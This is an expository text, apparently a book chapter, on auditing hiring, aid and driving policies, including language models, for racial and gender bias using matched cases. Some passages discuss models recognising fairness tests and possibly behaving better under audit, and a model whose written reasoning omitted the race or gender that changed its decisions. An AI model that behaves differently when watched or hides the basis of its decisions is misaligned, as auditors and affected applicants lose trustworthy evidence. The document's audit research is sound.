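In Kline and colleagues' study of 83,643 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. Kline and colleagues report a raw difference of 2.0 percentage points, which differs from the subtraction only because of rounding, and a difference of 2.1 points after adjusting for the other randomised characteristics. The gap is about 9% of the Black contact rate, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The two gaps are much closer in percentage points because contact rates were far higher in the later study by Kline and colleagues, so an auditor who reports only a ratio can make similar gaps look very different.

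Discrimination also varied by company, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but the standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A single policy could likewise show no average gap while favouring women for care work and men for warehouse work. An auditor should therefore take base cases from every kind of decision the policy makes and report the gap for each kind.

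### What software allows

No employer in either experiment saw the same résumé under two names, because that would have looked suspicious. Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs and never used a name twice at one company. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent a résumé with a White name to one employer and with an African-American name to another. A single pair proves little, because the employer may have preferred one résumé for reasons other than the name. Over thousands of applications, random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

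A policy permits a stricter comparison. The auditor can submit an application, record the decision, clear the policy's memory and submit the same application under another name. Write $Y_i(g)$ for the decision on base case $i$ with group signal $g$. Over $n$ base cases, the audited gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,Y_i(\text{White}) - Y_i(\text{Black})\,\big],$$

and the auditor observes both terms inside every bracket. An experiment on people normally yields only one of the two for any employer and résumé.

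Using text files instead of live testers also avoids most of the objections to testers. Two people are hard to match, and Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that testers know what the study is for and may act accordingly, even without meaning to. Testers are also expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine the result. With text files, an auditor can make eight versions of an applicant as easily as two, without taking up recruiters' time with fictitious applicants.

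However, if the deployed policy carries information from one case to the next, clearing its memory means the auditor is testing a slightly different system from the one in use.

### From a real file to a matched set

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) is an early application of the correspondence method to language models, and its procedure is a good guide to building matched cases and presenting them to a policy.

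In one audit, researchers used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, and transcribed the interviews. Real applications contain the odd formatting and rambling answers that a policy will have to process in use.

The base cases should also include some where the group signal could change the decision. A hiring policy that rejects an applicant under every name shows no gap for that applicant, and 83% of the ads in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study produced no callback for anyone. An auditor can look for borderline applicants by running the unaltered files through the policy first. The gap will usually be larger among borderline applicants than among all applicants, so the auditor has to say which gap the audit measured.

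Next, Gaebler and colleagues removed names, colleges, titles, third-person pronouns, and mentions of a husband or wife, of being a mother or father, or of ethnic background. Any of these details left in a file could contradict the group signal they were about to insert. As with Isley and colleagues' admissions files, the removal was incomplete. In the supplement to the published article, Gaebler and colleagues report that a statistical model could predict race and gender from the redacted files about as well as from the originals. The remaining clues are the same in every version of a file, so they can't produce a gap on their own, but they can weaken the inserted signal if the rest of the file still reads like the work of somebody from another group.

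The researchers made eight versions of each stripped file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. These form a *matched set*, which is like a matched pair but with more than two members. Each version got one of twenty full names for its group, drawn at random from a list based on North Carolina's voter file, with a matching title and pronouns. It also got one of three similar Texas universities, drawn without regard to group. Using many names keeps one unusual name from accounting for the result. Differences in university within a set would add noise without favouring a group, but an auditor could avoid this noise by using the same university for every version in the set.

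For a driving policy, an auditor could similarly rebuild a recorded approach to a crosswalk in a simulator and change only the pedestrian's appearance. Clothes, height, walk and timing would stay the same. The Portland researchers tried to ensure this by dressing six similar men alike. This extends the method by analogy, because the machine audits described in this section all used text.

Before recording any decisions, the auditor should check that the policy can detect the group signal in the cases. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. The main exceptions were refusals and garbled replies from weaker models. A driving policy can't answer that question, so an auditor would have to look for the distinction in the network's internal activity.

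The auditor must also check that nothing else has changed. With text, a character-by-character comparison will find any stray edit. The risk is greater when a language model writes the cases. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a model writing both versions of a résumé may alter how qualified the applicant seems. They have the model write a neutral résumé first and add the signal in a separate step. They also recommend using a different family of models to judge the résumés, in case a model prefers its own style.

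Every group should appear equally often with every base case, even when the files themselves are correct. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that their own experiment had broken this rule. When they reworded the instructions in one part of it, Black candidates scored 0.42 points lower than White candidates on a five-point scale. But a flaw in the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often, and those applications were 0.43 points worse to begin with. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the wording almost disappeared. Counting how often each group appeared with each base case would have caught the error.

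Finally, the auditor presents each version to the policy in a separate session, in random order. Order can matter even if the policy keeps no memory between sessions. A company might update its model halfway through the audit, and if all the White versions had gone first, the update would look like a racial gap. Running each version several times also helps, because many models' answers vary from run to run. In Gaebler and colleagues' early trials, ratings of a single file varied by around half a point on a five-point scale.

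### What the early audits found

The eight models that Gaebler and colleagues tested rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. In GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, withheld the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The published article, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), covers eleven models and describes the preference as slight. It would change hiring rates by a few percentage points.

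This is the opposite of the racial gap that the two résumé experiments found in human employers. The models worked from general training, a job description and instructions, and had not learned the task from the school district's past decisions. Gaebler and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the preference came from post-training, the later stage in which developers try to correct a model's biases. Their audit is good evidence that the method works on language models, but it cannot show whether a policy inherits unequal treatment from demonstrators. It also suggests that an engineer who fine-tunes such a model on recruiters' decisions may start from a model that already has a gap in the opposite direction to the one found in human employers.

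### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Other audits of language models have found penalties for women and minorities where Gaebler and colleagues found advantages, sometimes in the same models. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of the question explains much of the disagreement.

Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills and education, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and varied the names to suggest four racial groups and two sexes. Fourteen models rated the resulting 600 appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several.

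When the models rated appeals singly, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 below, a gap that could be due to chance, and Black claimants did not differ from White claimants. The same models appeared to favour Asian claimants in one format and penalise them in the other, though both effects are very small.

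How the models divided the money depended on how visible the comparison was. In bundles Lukk calls *transparent*, the appeals were identical except for the names. The typical model split the money equally in every transparent bundle that varied race or gender. In *disguised* bundles, each name came with a different story, and the stories rotated among the groups from bundle to bundle so that no group had better stories overall. With disguised bundles, equal splits fell to 2% of those that varied race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

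Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate disparities. That may be right, but the dollar figures probably exaggerate by how much. They are averages of absolute differences, so random variation makes them positive even if a model favors neither side. This inflates the average for disguised bundles, which vary a lot, but not for equal splits, which don't vary.

### Testing the reversal elsewhere

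Vohra and Ravikiran asked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have public weights, and the other three were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they paired each of 12 synthetic profiles with 40 names. The models rated applications individually, made a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked them in groups of four, with ties allowed.

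The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). One or two of these would normally look significant by chance, so they applied a standard correction, after which none was significant. Their main test was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

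The choice of main test was odd, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants and the clearest reversal was for Asian claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the change for every group in every field. None of the estimates differed clearly from zero, but the intervals were wide. For Asian job applicants, the estimate was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24.

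Some of the rating advantage may be real. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half of Lukk's figure for aid, and the interval just excluded zero before the correction. For rankings, the researchers later added four times as much hiring data as they had at first. The combined results ruled out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk reported for Asian claimants. The researchers could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

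They also checked whether their method could find a known disparity by planting artificial ones in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close to the true values, but their intervals included zero. The disparities in dispute are about as small as these last two, so this check cannot show that the main experiment would have detected them.

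When the same five models judged Lukk's aid appeals, they rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher and ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower. Both effects were in the directions Lukk had reported, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may be specific to charitable appeals, or it may depend on forcing a model to rank identical applications, which Vohra and Ravikiran chose not to do. It may also have been too small for them to detect. It is not yet safe to assume that ranking reverses the direction of bias in hiring, or that a policy that passes an audit in one format would pass in another.

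An applicant's place in the list had at least as large a measured effect as race. Candidates listed first in the disguised bundles gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049. Either effect could be the larger one, since the interval for the difference runs from −0.167 to 0.057. But an auditor who always listed the White candidate first could create an apparent racial gap as large as any real one in the experiment. Rotating the order prevents this, and querying each applicant separately removes the order effect altogether.

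### When the test looks like a test

A more basic objection is that a policy might detect an audit and behave better than it does in use, in which case the audit would measure only its behaviour under test.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by opening a new session, showing a model a request it had received and asking what the request was for. In one version of this question the model chose from a list that included a test of fairness. In another it answered in its own words. They asked about four kinds of bundle:

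| How the four applications differed | Bundles tied | Called a fairness test, own words | Called a fairness test, from list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

Models clearly identified the transparent audit. The figures for disguised bundles depend on how the researchers asked. When models picked from a list, they chose the fairness test for 74% of the bundles in the last row, which contained no demographic contrast, so seeing that option probably prompted the answer. The answers in the models' own words are more informative, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

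The ties are harder to interpret. Lukk offers three explanations for equal splitting: the models detect an audit, the task resembles bias tests in their training, or equal shares are correct for equal appeals. Lukk also found that models split money equally in only 3% of bundles that varied the cause of the claimant's need, such as a layoff or drinking, and inferred that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. The second row of the table weakens that argument, because the models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. The cause of someone's need is relevant to a charity, but a hobby is irrelevant to most jobs, so equal treatment of equal applications would explain both results. However, the models called the hobby bundles fairness tests just as often, so the experiment can't show whether they tied applicants out of fairness or because they recognized a test.

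A transparent side-by-side comparison is a poor test for disparate treatment. These models tied the applicants in every such bundle, and presumably would have done so even if they treated the same applicants differently when evaluating them separately.

Querying the members of a pair separately avoids the most obvious clue, a row of identical applications. When models were asked about single applications and answered in their own words, they called none of them fairness tests. When they chose from the list instead, the share they labeled as fairness tests ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the list inflated the figures for bundles, these results are weak evidence of recognition, but they are a reason not to assume that separate queries are undetectable.

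### Making the cases realistic

To keep the policy from recognizing a test, auditors usually make the cases varied and realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that realism can change the result a great deal, even when the model evaluates one candidate at a time.

An initial, simple hiring test with instructions not to discriminate showed almost no gap. When the test also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, along with various other changes to the task, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%.

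The gap also depended on how the models answered. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6–9% when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first. It returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

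These results don't show that the models had recognised the simple test, because added context also changes the task, and a stricter standard changes which candidates are borderline. As with the drivers in the rain, the same preference can have no effect on decisions at one standard and a large effect at another. Whichever explanation is right, the practical lesson for an auditor is to use the deployed system's actual prompt, output format and selection rate.

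Paired cases revealed disparate treatment that the models' written reasoning did not. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 *discordant pairs*, which are matched pairs whose members get different decisions. In each pair, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on the same résumé changed with the group signal. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender in these cases, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

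Realistic cases also have limits. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which any real screening would include. Lukk's appeals had no pictures, fundraising targets or record of earlier donations. Lukk considered editing real campaigns but decided against it because they also differ in length, complexity and urgency, and standardising these would remove much of their realism. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the gaps they found may not be the same size in newer models.

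Disguise also makes an audit less precise. When four applicants differ in quality as well as race, most of the variation in their ranks is unrelated to race. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring rankings, the margin of error for the Black–White gap was about 0.11 positions with 150 bundles per model and about 0.05 with 750. The effect that Lukk reported is only 0.067, which is smaller than the margin with 150 bundles. Vohra and Ravikiran also used bundles with names from only one group, which are a useful addition because they show the size of the gap that the method produces when no real gap exists.

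How much recognising a test matters for a cloned policy depends on what else the policy has learned. A driving network trained only on camera images and pedal positions has probably learned nothing about bias tests, though it may behave differently in a simulator because the images look artificial. A hiring policy built on a language model could well recognise a test. The auditor could borrow a precaution from Kline and colleagues and submit the two versions of an application days apart, mixed in with real applications and through the same channel. The policy would then receive the real prompt and the real mix of cases, and each pair would still differ only in the name. None of the language-model audits described here tried this.

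## What a group signal carries besides group membership

When an auditor changes "Emily" to "Lakisha" on a résumé, a reader may infer more from the new name than the applicant's race. If a policy accepts the first version and rejects the second, the name made the difference, but it is harder to tell whether the policy responded to apparent race, apparent social class, or something else associated with the name. The same problem arises with a face, an accent or a sentence stating someone's ethnicity.

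### What people infer from a name

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people in the United States, recruited online, which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. He chose first names from New York State birth records, which list the mother's race and education, so he could find names that were equally likely to belong to children of Black mothers but differed in class. About 92% of children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'.

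Class affected which race people perceived. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were in the lowest quarter for mother's education, but only 59.5% of the time when they were in the highest. Surnames also affected perceived race. Respondents recognized Black first names as Black 75.0% of the time with no surname, 82.5% with a mostly Black surname such as Washington, and 66.5% with a mostly White one such as Becker.

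An auditor who picks the names that signal race most clearly will tend to pick names that less educated mothers chose. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did, so a name-based audit mostly measures how a policy treats the minority of Black applicants who have such names.

Researchers disagree about how much the class signal matters. Using five surveys, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* that people infer class from names, whereas some earlier work suggested that distinctive names signal only race, or that any class signal doesn't change people's decisions. If people infer class, it could explain a gap in treatment, but the inference alone doesn't show that class caused the gap.

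Names suggest traits other than race and gender. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and found wide variation even among names associated with the same race and gender. Johfre (2020) found that most of 228 American names strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. A test that uses names to signal race could therefore measure the effect of age instead if the names are chosen carelessly.

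A language model's output may also depend on properties of a name that no human reader would notice, such as its token count. Rare names usually take more tokens than common ones. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a name's token count affected the results.

### Cues other than names

Keita and colleagues tested a larger bundle of signals. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. For example, one applicant appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one, with the same work history. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources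 expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Much of this gap came from the adjectives. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptive wording. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations. A male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. If men and women describe themselves in these different ways, the full gap is the better guide to what applicants will experience. But the researchers had not validated the wording with human raters, and an auditor who reported only the full gap would have overstated the effect of a name.

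Stating someone's race outright is simpler than implying it with a name, but the explicit label may itself make a model's output less biased. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, predicted that language models would treat patients equally when told their race and unequally when only a name suggested it. They gave four models six pain cases in both forms, and in neither form did they find a difference between groups that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe strong opioids, so the experiment leaves open whether explicit labels hide a disparity that would appear with names.

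A much larger experiment that Young and Matthews cite suggests that cues for the same group are not interchangeable. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and that both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. An auditor who swapped names on files written in standard English would have missed this effect of dialect.

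### The usual remedies

Using many names per group limits how much the quirks of any one name affect the results. In a supplementary analysis of their audit, Gaebler and colleagues found that individual names had small effects and that allowing for them barely changed the estimated gaps. But averaging over names can't remove the effect of something that all the names in a group share. If all the Black names suggest a poorer background than the White names do, the average gap still includes any effect of class.

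Another common precaution is to ask the policy which group it perceives. In a check on 504 of their applications, Keita and colleagues found that four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%. The models mostly answered that they could not tell. The comparison between Black and White applicants was therefore more a comparison between applicants whose ethnicity was obvious and applicants whose ethnicity was not. Even a perfect score on such a check shows only that the policy can detect the group, not what else it infers from the cue.

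An auditor can also cross race with class by pairing names of each race with both high and low class signals. If the racial gap is the same at each level, class is a less plausible explanation for it. But class also affects whether a reader perceives race at all. Suppose a policy penalises anyone it perceives as Black by five percentage points, ignores class, recognises Black names at the rates in Gaddis's survey, and never mistakes a White name for a Black one. The gap will be 4.6 points for names in the lowest quarter by mother's education and 3.0 points for those in the highest. An auditor might conclude that a middle-class background protects Black applicants, when the policy had failed to recognise more of them as Black. Dividing each gap by the recognition rate would correct this, but only if the auditor measures recognition in the policy itself, because its associations may differ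 from those of survey respondents.

An auditor can signal class through details in the file instead of through names, but readers can interpret the same detail differently for different groups. A reader might take an expensive address as a sign of inherited wealth for an applicant from one group and of professional success for an applicant from another. The ratings that Elder and Hayes published partly solve this problem, because an auditor can use them to choose names that signal race clearly but differ less in other respects.

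### Equal files, unequal spread

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a problem that would remain even if a name signalled only race. Neumark (2012) sets out their argument in detail in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

Suppose an employer hires any applicant whose total quality reaches a bar $c$. Total quality is the sum of what the file shows, $x$, and what it doesn't show, $u$. A researcher makes $x$ the same for Black and White applicants, and $u$ averages zero in both groups. The groups differ only in that $u$ varies more in one than in the other.

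If the file is weak, only people with an unusually high $u$ reach the bar, and the group with more variation has more such people. If the file is strong, only people with an unusually low $u$ miss the bar, and the group with more variation has more of those too. An employer who applies the same bar to everyone will therefore hire more people from the variable group when the files are weak, and fewer when they are strong. If $u$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of being hired is

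$$\Pr(\text{hire}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, illustrated this with variances of 2.25 for Black applicants and 1 for White applicants, or standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. With these values, the formula gives the following hiring rates.

| File strength | Bar for White / Black applicants | White hired | Black hired | What an auditor would conclude |
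|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 / 0 | 15.9% | 25.2% | Employers favour Black applicants |
| +1 | 0 / 0 | 84.1% | 74.8% | Employers favour White applicants |
| −0.5 | 0 / 0.25 | 30.9% | 30.9% | Employers treat both equally |

All three conclusions are wrong if discrimination means holding one group to a higher bar. In the first two rows, everyone faces the same bar. In the third, Black applicants face a higher bar, but their greater variation exactly hides it.

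Heckman thought this could explain the results of real in-person audits. In 241 paired tests in Washington, only the White tester got the job 19.1% of the time and only the Black tester 5.8% of the time. In 145 tests in Denver, the figures were 4.8% and 8.3%. He argued that such patterns might reflect how well qualified the researchers had made their testers. This is only a possibility, because researchers usually don't know which group varies more or whether the files are strong or weak by the employer's standard, and applying the argument to a particular audit requires knowing both.

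### Neumark's correction

Neumark noticed that a difference between groups in the spread of unseen qualities should be detectable. If these qualities vary more in one group, the qualifications shown in an application matter less to whether a member of that group meets the hiring standard, so an extra qualification will raise that group's hiring rate less. An auditor can measure this effect by sending out applications of varying strength, then use it to infer the difference in spread.

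Fix the White standard deviation at 1 and let $\sigma$ be the Black standard deviation. Let $\beta$ be the value of a qualification $x$, and let $\gamma$ be the amount that employers add to a Black applicant's perceived quality, which is negative if they discriminate. Then

$$\Pr(\text{hire} \mid \text{White}) = \Phi(\beta x - c), \qquad \Pr(\text{hire} \mid \text{Black}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta x + \gamma - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

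In the third row of the table, the audit showed no gap. If the auditor also sends files with a strength of +0.5, White hiring rises from 30.9% to 69.1%, but Black hiring rises only to 56.6%. On the standard normal curve, the White rate moves from −0.5 to +0.5, a rise of 1, while the Black rate moves from −0.5 to +0.17, a rise of 0.67. Dividing 1 by 0.67 gives the Black standard deviation, 1.5. Halfway between the two files, the Black rate is at −0.17, and multiplying this by 1.5 gives the hidden penalty, −0.25.

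This works only if employers use a threshold, if unseen qualities follow a normal or other known distribution, and if a qualification adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. An employer who discriminates by giving Black applicants less credit for the same degree would also produce a flatter response. If the files include several qualifications, an auditor can check whether the effect of each one is weaker for Black applicants by the same proportion, as a difference in spread implies. But an employer who discounted every qualification by the same proportion would pass this check.

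Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent both stronger and weaker résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. Better résumés had raised callback rates from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. In his main analysis, unseen qualities varied between 1.15 and 1.37 times as much for Black applicants as for White applicants. Correcting for this difference raised the estimated penalty for being Black from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. Neumark considers this stronger evidence of discrimination. However, the corrected estimates are much less precise, with standard errors of about 4 points instead of less than 1, and he could not reject the possibility that unseen qualities varied equally in both groups.

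In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to all ten experiments they could find with suitable data. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after the correction. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may only reflect the method's imprecision, but the results are a good reason to vary the strength of the files in any new audit.

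### A policy that sees only the file

When an auditor sends fictitious applications to a hiring policy that reads only the file, the auditor controls everything the policy receives, and the applicants have no unseen qualities that could affect its decision. If changing only the name changes the decision, that is disparate treatment. Heckman and Siegelman's argument can't overturn that result, but it is relevant to where the gap came from and whether it would appear with other files.

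Suppose that recruiters interviewed every applicant, observed $u$ and applied the same bar to everyone, but the records contain only the file, the applicant's race and the decision. A policy that clones these recruiters learns the hiring rates in the first two rows of the table. If it samples its actions, a paired test will find a gap of about nine points, favoring one group when files are weak and the other when they are strong. None of this gap is inherited, because the recruiters treated equally good applicants alike. In the earlier example of drivers responding to posture, the hidden cue was more common in one group, but here the groups have the same average and a difference in spread is enough to produce the gap.

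Now suppose that the recruiters saw only the files and used an applicant's race to guess how far the unseen qualities might differ from the average. They would then have treated identical files differently themselves, and the policy would have inherited this from them. The records could look the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to find out what the recruiters saw.

The gap also depends on how the company turns probabilities into decisions. If recruiters applied the same bar to both groups, the hiring probability passes one half at the same file strength for both, whatever their spreads, so a policy that always takes the most likely action would show no gap. If recruiters set the bar at 0.25 for Black applicants and 0 for White applicants, this policy would treat equally strong Black and White applicants differently only when their file strength was between 0 and 0.25, where the recruiters'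 own standards disagreed.

The same fair recruiters would lead to a different result if the company invited only applicants with a score of at least 80%. White applicants would then need a file strength of 0.84, and Black applicants would need 1.26. With a cut-off of 20%, White applicants would need −0.84 and Black applicants −1.26, so the policy would favour Black applicants. These results follow from the model, but nobody seems to have tested them on a trained policy.

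Neumark regards gaps that come only from a difference in spread as largely an artefact of sending employers a narrow range of files, and he notes that legal writers don't generally treat them as discrimination. That is less reassuring for a policy that makes thousands of decisions, because any real applicant whose file is as strong as those tested would face the gap. An auditor of software can easily submit weak, middling and strong files under both names and report the gap at each level. This doesn't require assuming normal distributions, but separating a higher bar from a wider spread still requires Neumark's assumptions or similar ones.

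### Whether race can vary on its own

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the model behind most tests for discrimination is wrong because it treats race as something a researcher could change in an otherwise identical person. In her view, discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. Deciding whether an action is discriminatory requires an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of fair treatment, and a measured effect of race can't supply either.

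In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question the diagrams researchers often draw in which sex causes a person's choice of university department or career goals, as if sex were separate from these patterns. They compare sex with religion. Beliefs and practices are part of what a person's religious status consists of, rather than effects of it. If social patterns likewise make up what it means to be a woman, then removing them one by one does not leave "sex on its own" for a researcher to vary.

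Defenders of causal methods reply that researchers don't need to change anyone's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effect of perceived race. A decision-maker forms that perception at a particular moment, so a researcher can in principle change it without changing the earlier life of the person being perceived. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race has many components and suggest studying them separately. A researcher can expose people to a racial cue, as in a correspondence experiment, or vary one component within a single racial group.

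Hu and Kohler-Hausmann took up this reply in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024). They note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, and that courts may accept or reject discrimination claims on that basis. But if perceiving someone as Black involves assumptions about neighbourhood, schooling and class, a researcher who removes those assumptions to isolate race may remove part of what the decision-maker reacted to.

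This dispute is more about how to interpret the measurement than about the measurement itself. An auditor can change a name in a text file, and if a policy then invites fewer applicants, that is a fact about the policy whichever theory of race is correct. But the auditor has to decide which other details should change with the name, such as attendance at a historically Black college or membership in a women's engineering society. Keeping these details when the name changes produces an odd applicant, and changing them may alter the applicant's apparent qualifications. The critics are right that statistics can't settle which version is the proper comparison, because that depends on which differences an employer may fairly consider. An auditor should therefore state the choice and the reason for it.

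### Proxies that a name test holds fixed

A paired test measures only the response to what differs within the pair. Suppose a policy ignores names but invites 30% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 50% of otherwise similar applicants from elsewhere. Both members of each pair have the same address, so the audited gap is zero. If 60% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants live in that neighbourhood, the policy invites 38% of Black applicants and 46% of White applicants.

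If recruiters avoided a neighbourhood because of who lived there, a policy cloned from their decisions could inherit all of their prejudice through applicants' addresses and still perfectly pass a test that changes only applicants' names.

Removing names from real applications can do little to equalise outcomes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious group markers from real applications and gave them to GPT-3.5, the ratios between groups' selection rates changed relatively little. The remaining differences do not prove that the model used proxies unfairly, since real applicants also differ in experience and in how they interview.

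An auditor who suspects a proxy can test it in the same way as a name. To test neighbourhood, the auditor keeps the name fixed and swaps the address for one in an area with similar incomes, at the same distance from the job, but with a different racial make-up. Matching on income and distance rules out two non-racial explanations for a gap in the policy's decisions. This method only tests proxies the auditor has thought of, and a policy may respond to combinations of details that nobody would suspect.

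Another approach is to change many details at once, as Keita and colleagues did. This is more likely to reveal that some of the details affect the policy, but it makes it harder to tell which ones. Keita and colleagues also cite *PopResume*, a 2026 project by Yu and colleagues that separates disparities due to qualifications from those due to demographic proxies. To make that separation, someone has to decide which details count as qualifications.

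### Pedestrians the car fails to see

With images, the group signal can affect whether the policy detects the person. An auditor who darkens a simulated pedestrian's skin also changes the contrast between the pedestrian and the background, and a car that fails to detect her will appear to refuse to yield. In a text audit, by contrast, a policy that doesn't recognise a name as Black will look fairer than it is.

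Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the test scenes take place by day and half at night. The car detects every White pedestrian, and every Black pedestrian by day, but only 60% of Black pedestrians at night. It yields to 80% of the people it detects by day and 40% of those it detects at night, regardless of race, and never yields to anyone it hasn't detected. Overall it yields to 60% of White pedestrians and 52% of Black pedestrians, an eight-point gap that comes entirely from perception.

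Counting only the pedestrians whom the car detected is a misleading correction. The car yields to 60% of the White pedestrians it detects and 65% of the Black ones, so it seems to favour Black pedestrians. This difference arises because the car misses many of the Black pedestrians at night, when it yields less often to anyone. A better correction is to keep only the matched pairs in which the car detected both members. Each group then contains the same mixture of scenes, and the car yields to 65% of both. This comparison leaves out the dark scenes where the car performs worst, so the auditor should report the detection gap next to it.

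This requires a car with a separate detection system whose output the auditor can read. The auditor could also bypass the detector and give the pedestrian's true position directly to the planner, the part of the system that decides whether to brake. If the planner still received the racial cue, any remaining gap would have to come from its decision. If it received only a position and speed, it could not treat the two pedestrians differently, and the test would be uninformative.

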